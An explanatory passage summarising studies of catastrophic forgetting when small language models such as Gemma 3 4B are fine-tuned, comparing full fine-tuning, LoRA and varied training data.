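Bohnet and colleagues measured catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training, in Gemma 3 4B. They tested the model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that it had to answer from memory. After full fine-tuning on 64 examples of part-of-speech labelling, its accuracy on these questions fell to zero. When given instructions for another task, it labelled the words in the instructions instead of following them.

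At the lowest of three learning rates, the model avoided the worst of the forgetting but failed to learn the new task. LoRA preserved general knowledge with 64 examples, but with 512 the model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell below 20%. Labelling accuracy peaked at 8,192 examples, by which point the model had lost much more of its general knowledge. Adding training data to improve an adapter may make the model worse at other tasks.

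These results come from single runs in which the researchers deliberately left out common precautions, such as stopping early. They show that fine-tuning with standard settings can destroy a small model's knowledge, but not that fine-tuning has to. Varied training data seems to be much less harmful. He and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on long passages from old books. It rose from 7.38 to 7.49 (1.5%) after LoRA training without demonstrations and to 7.45 (0.9%) after many-shot training. But predicting the text of books is an easier test than following new instructions, so it could miss the kind of damage that Bohnet and colleagues saw.

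The damage from LoRA is also reversible, because the original weights are unchanged. A bank could use an adapter to sort messages and switch it off when the same model answers customers' questions.
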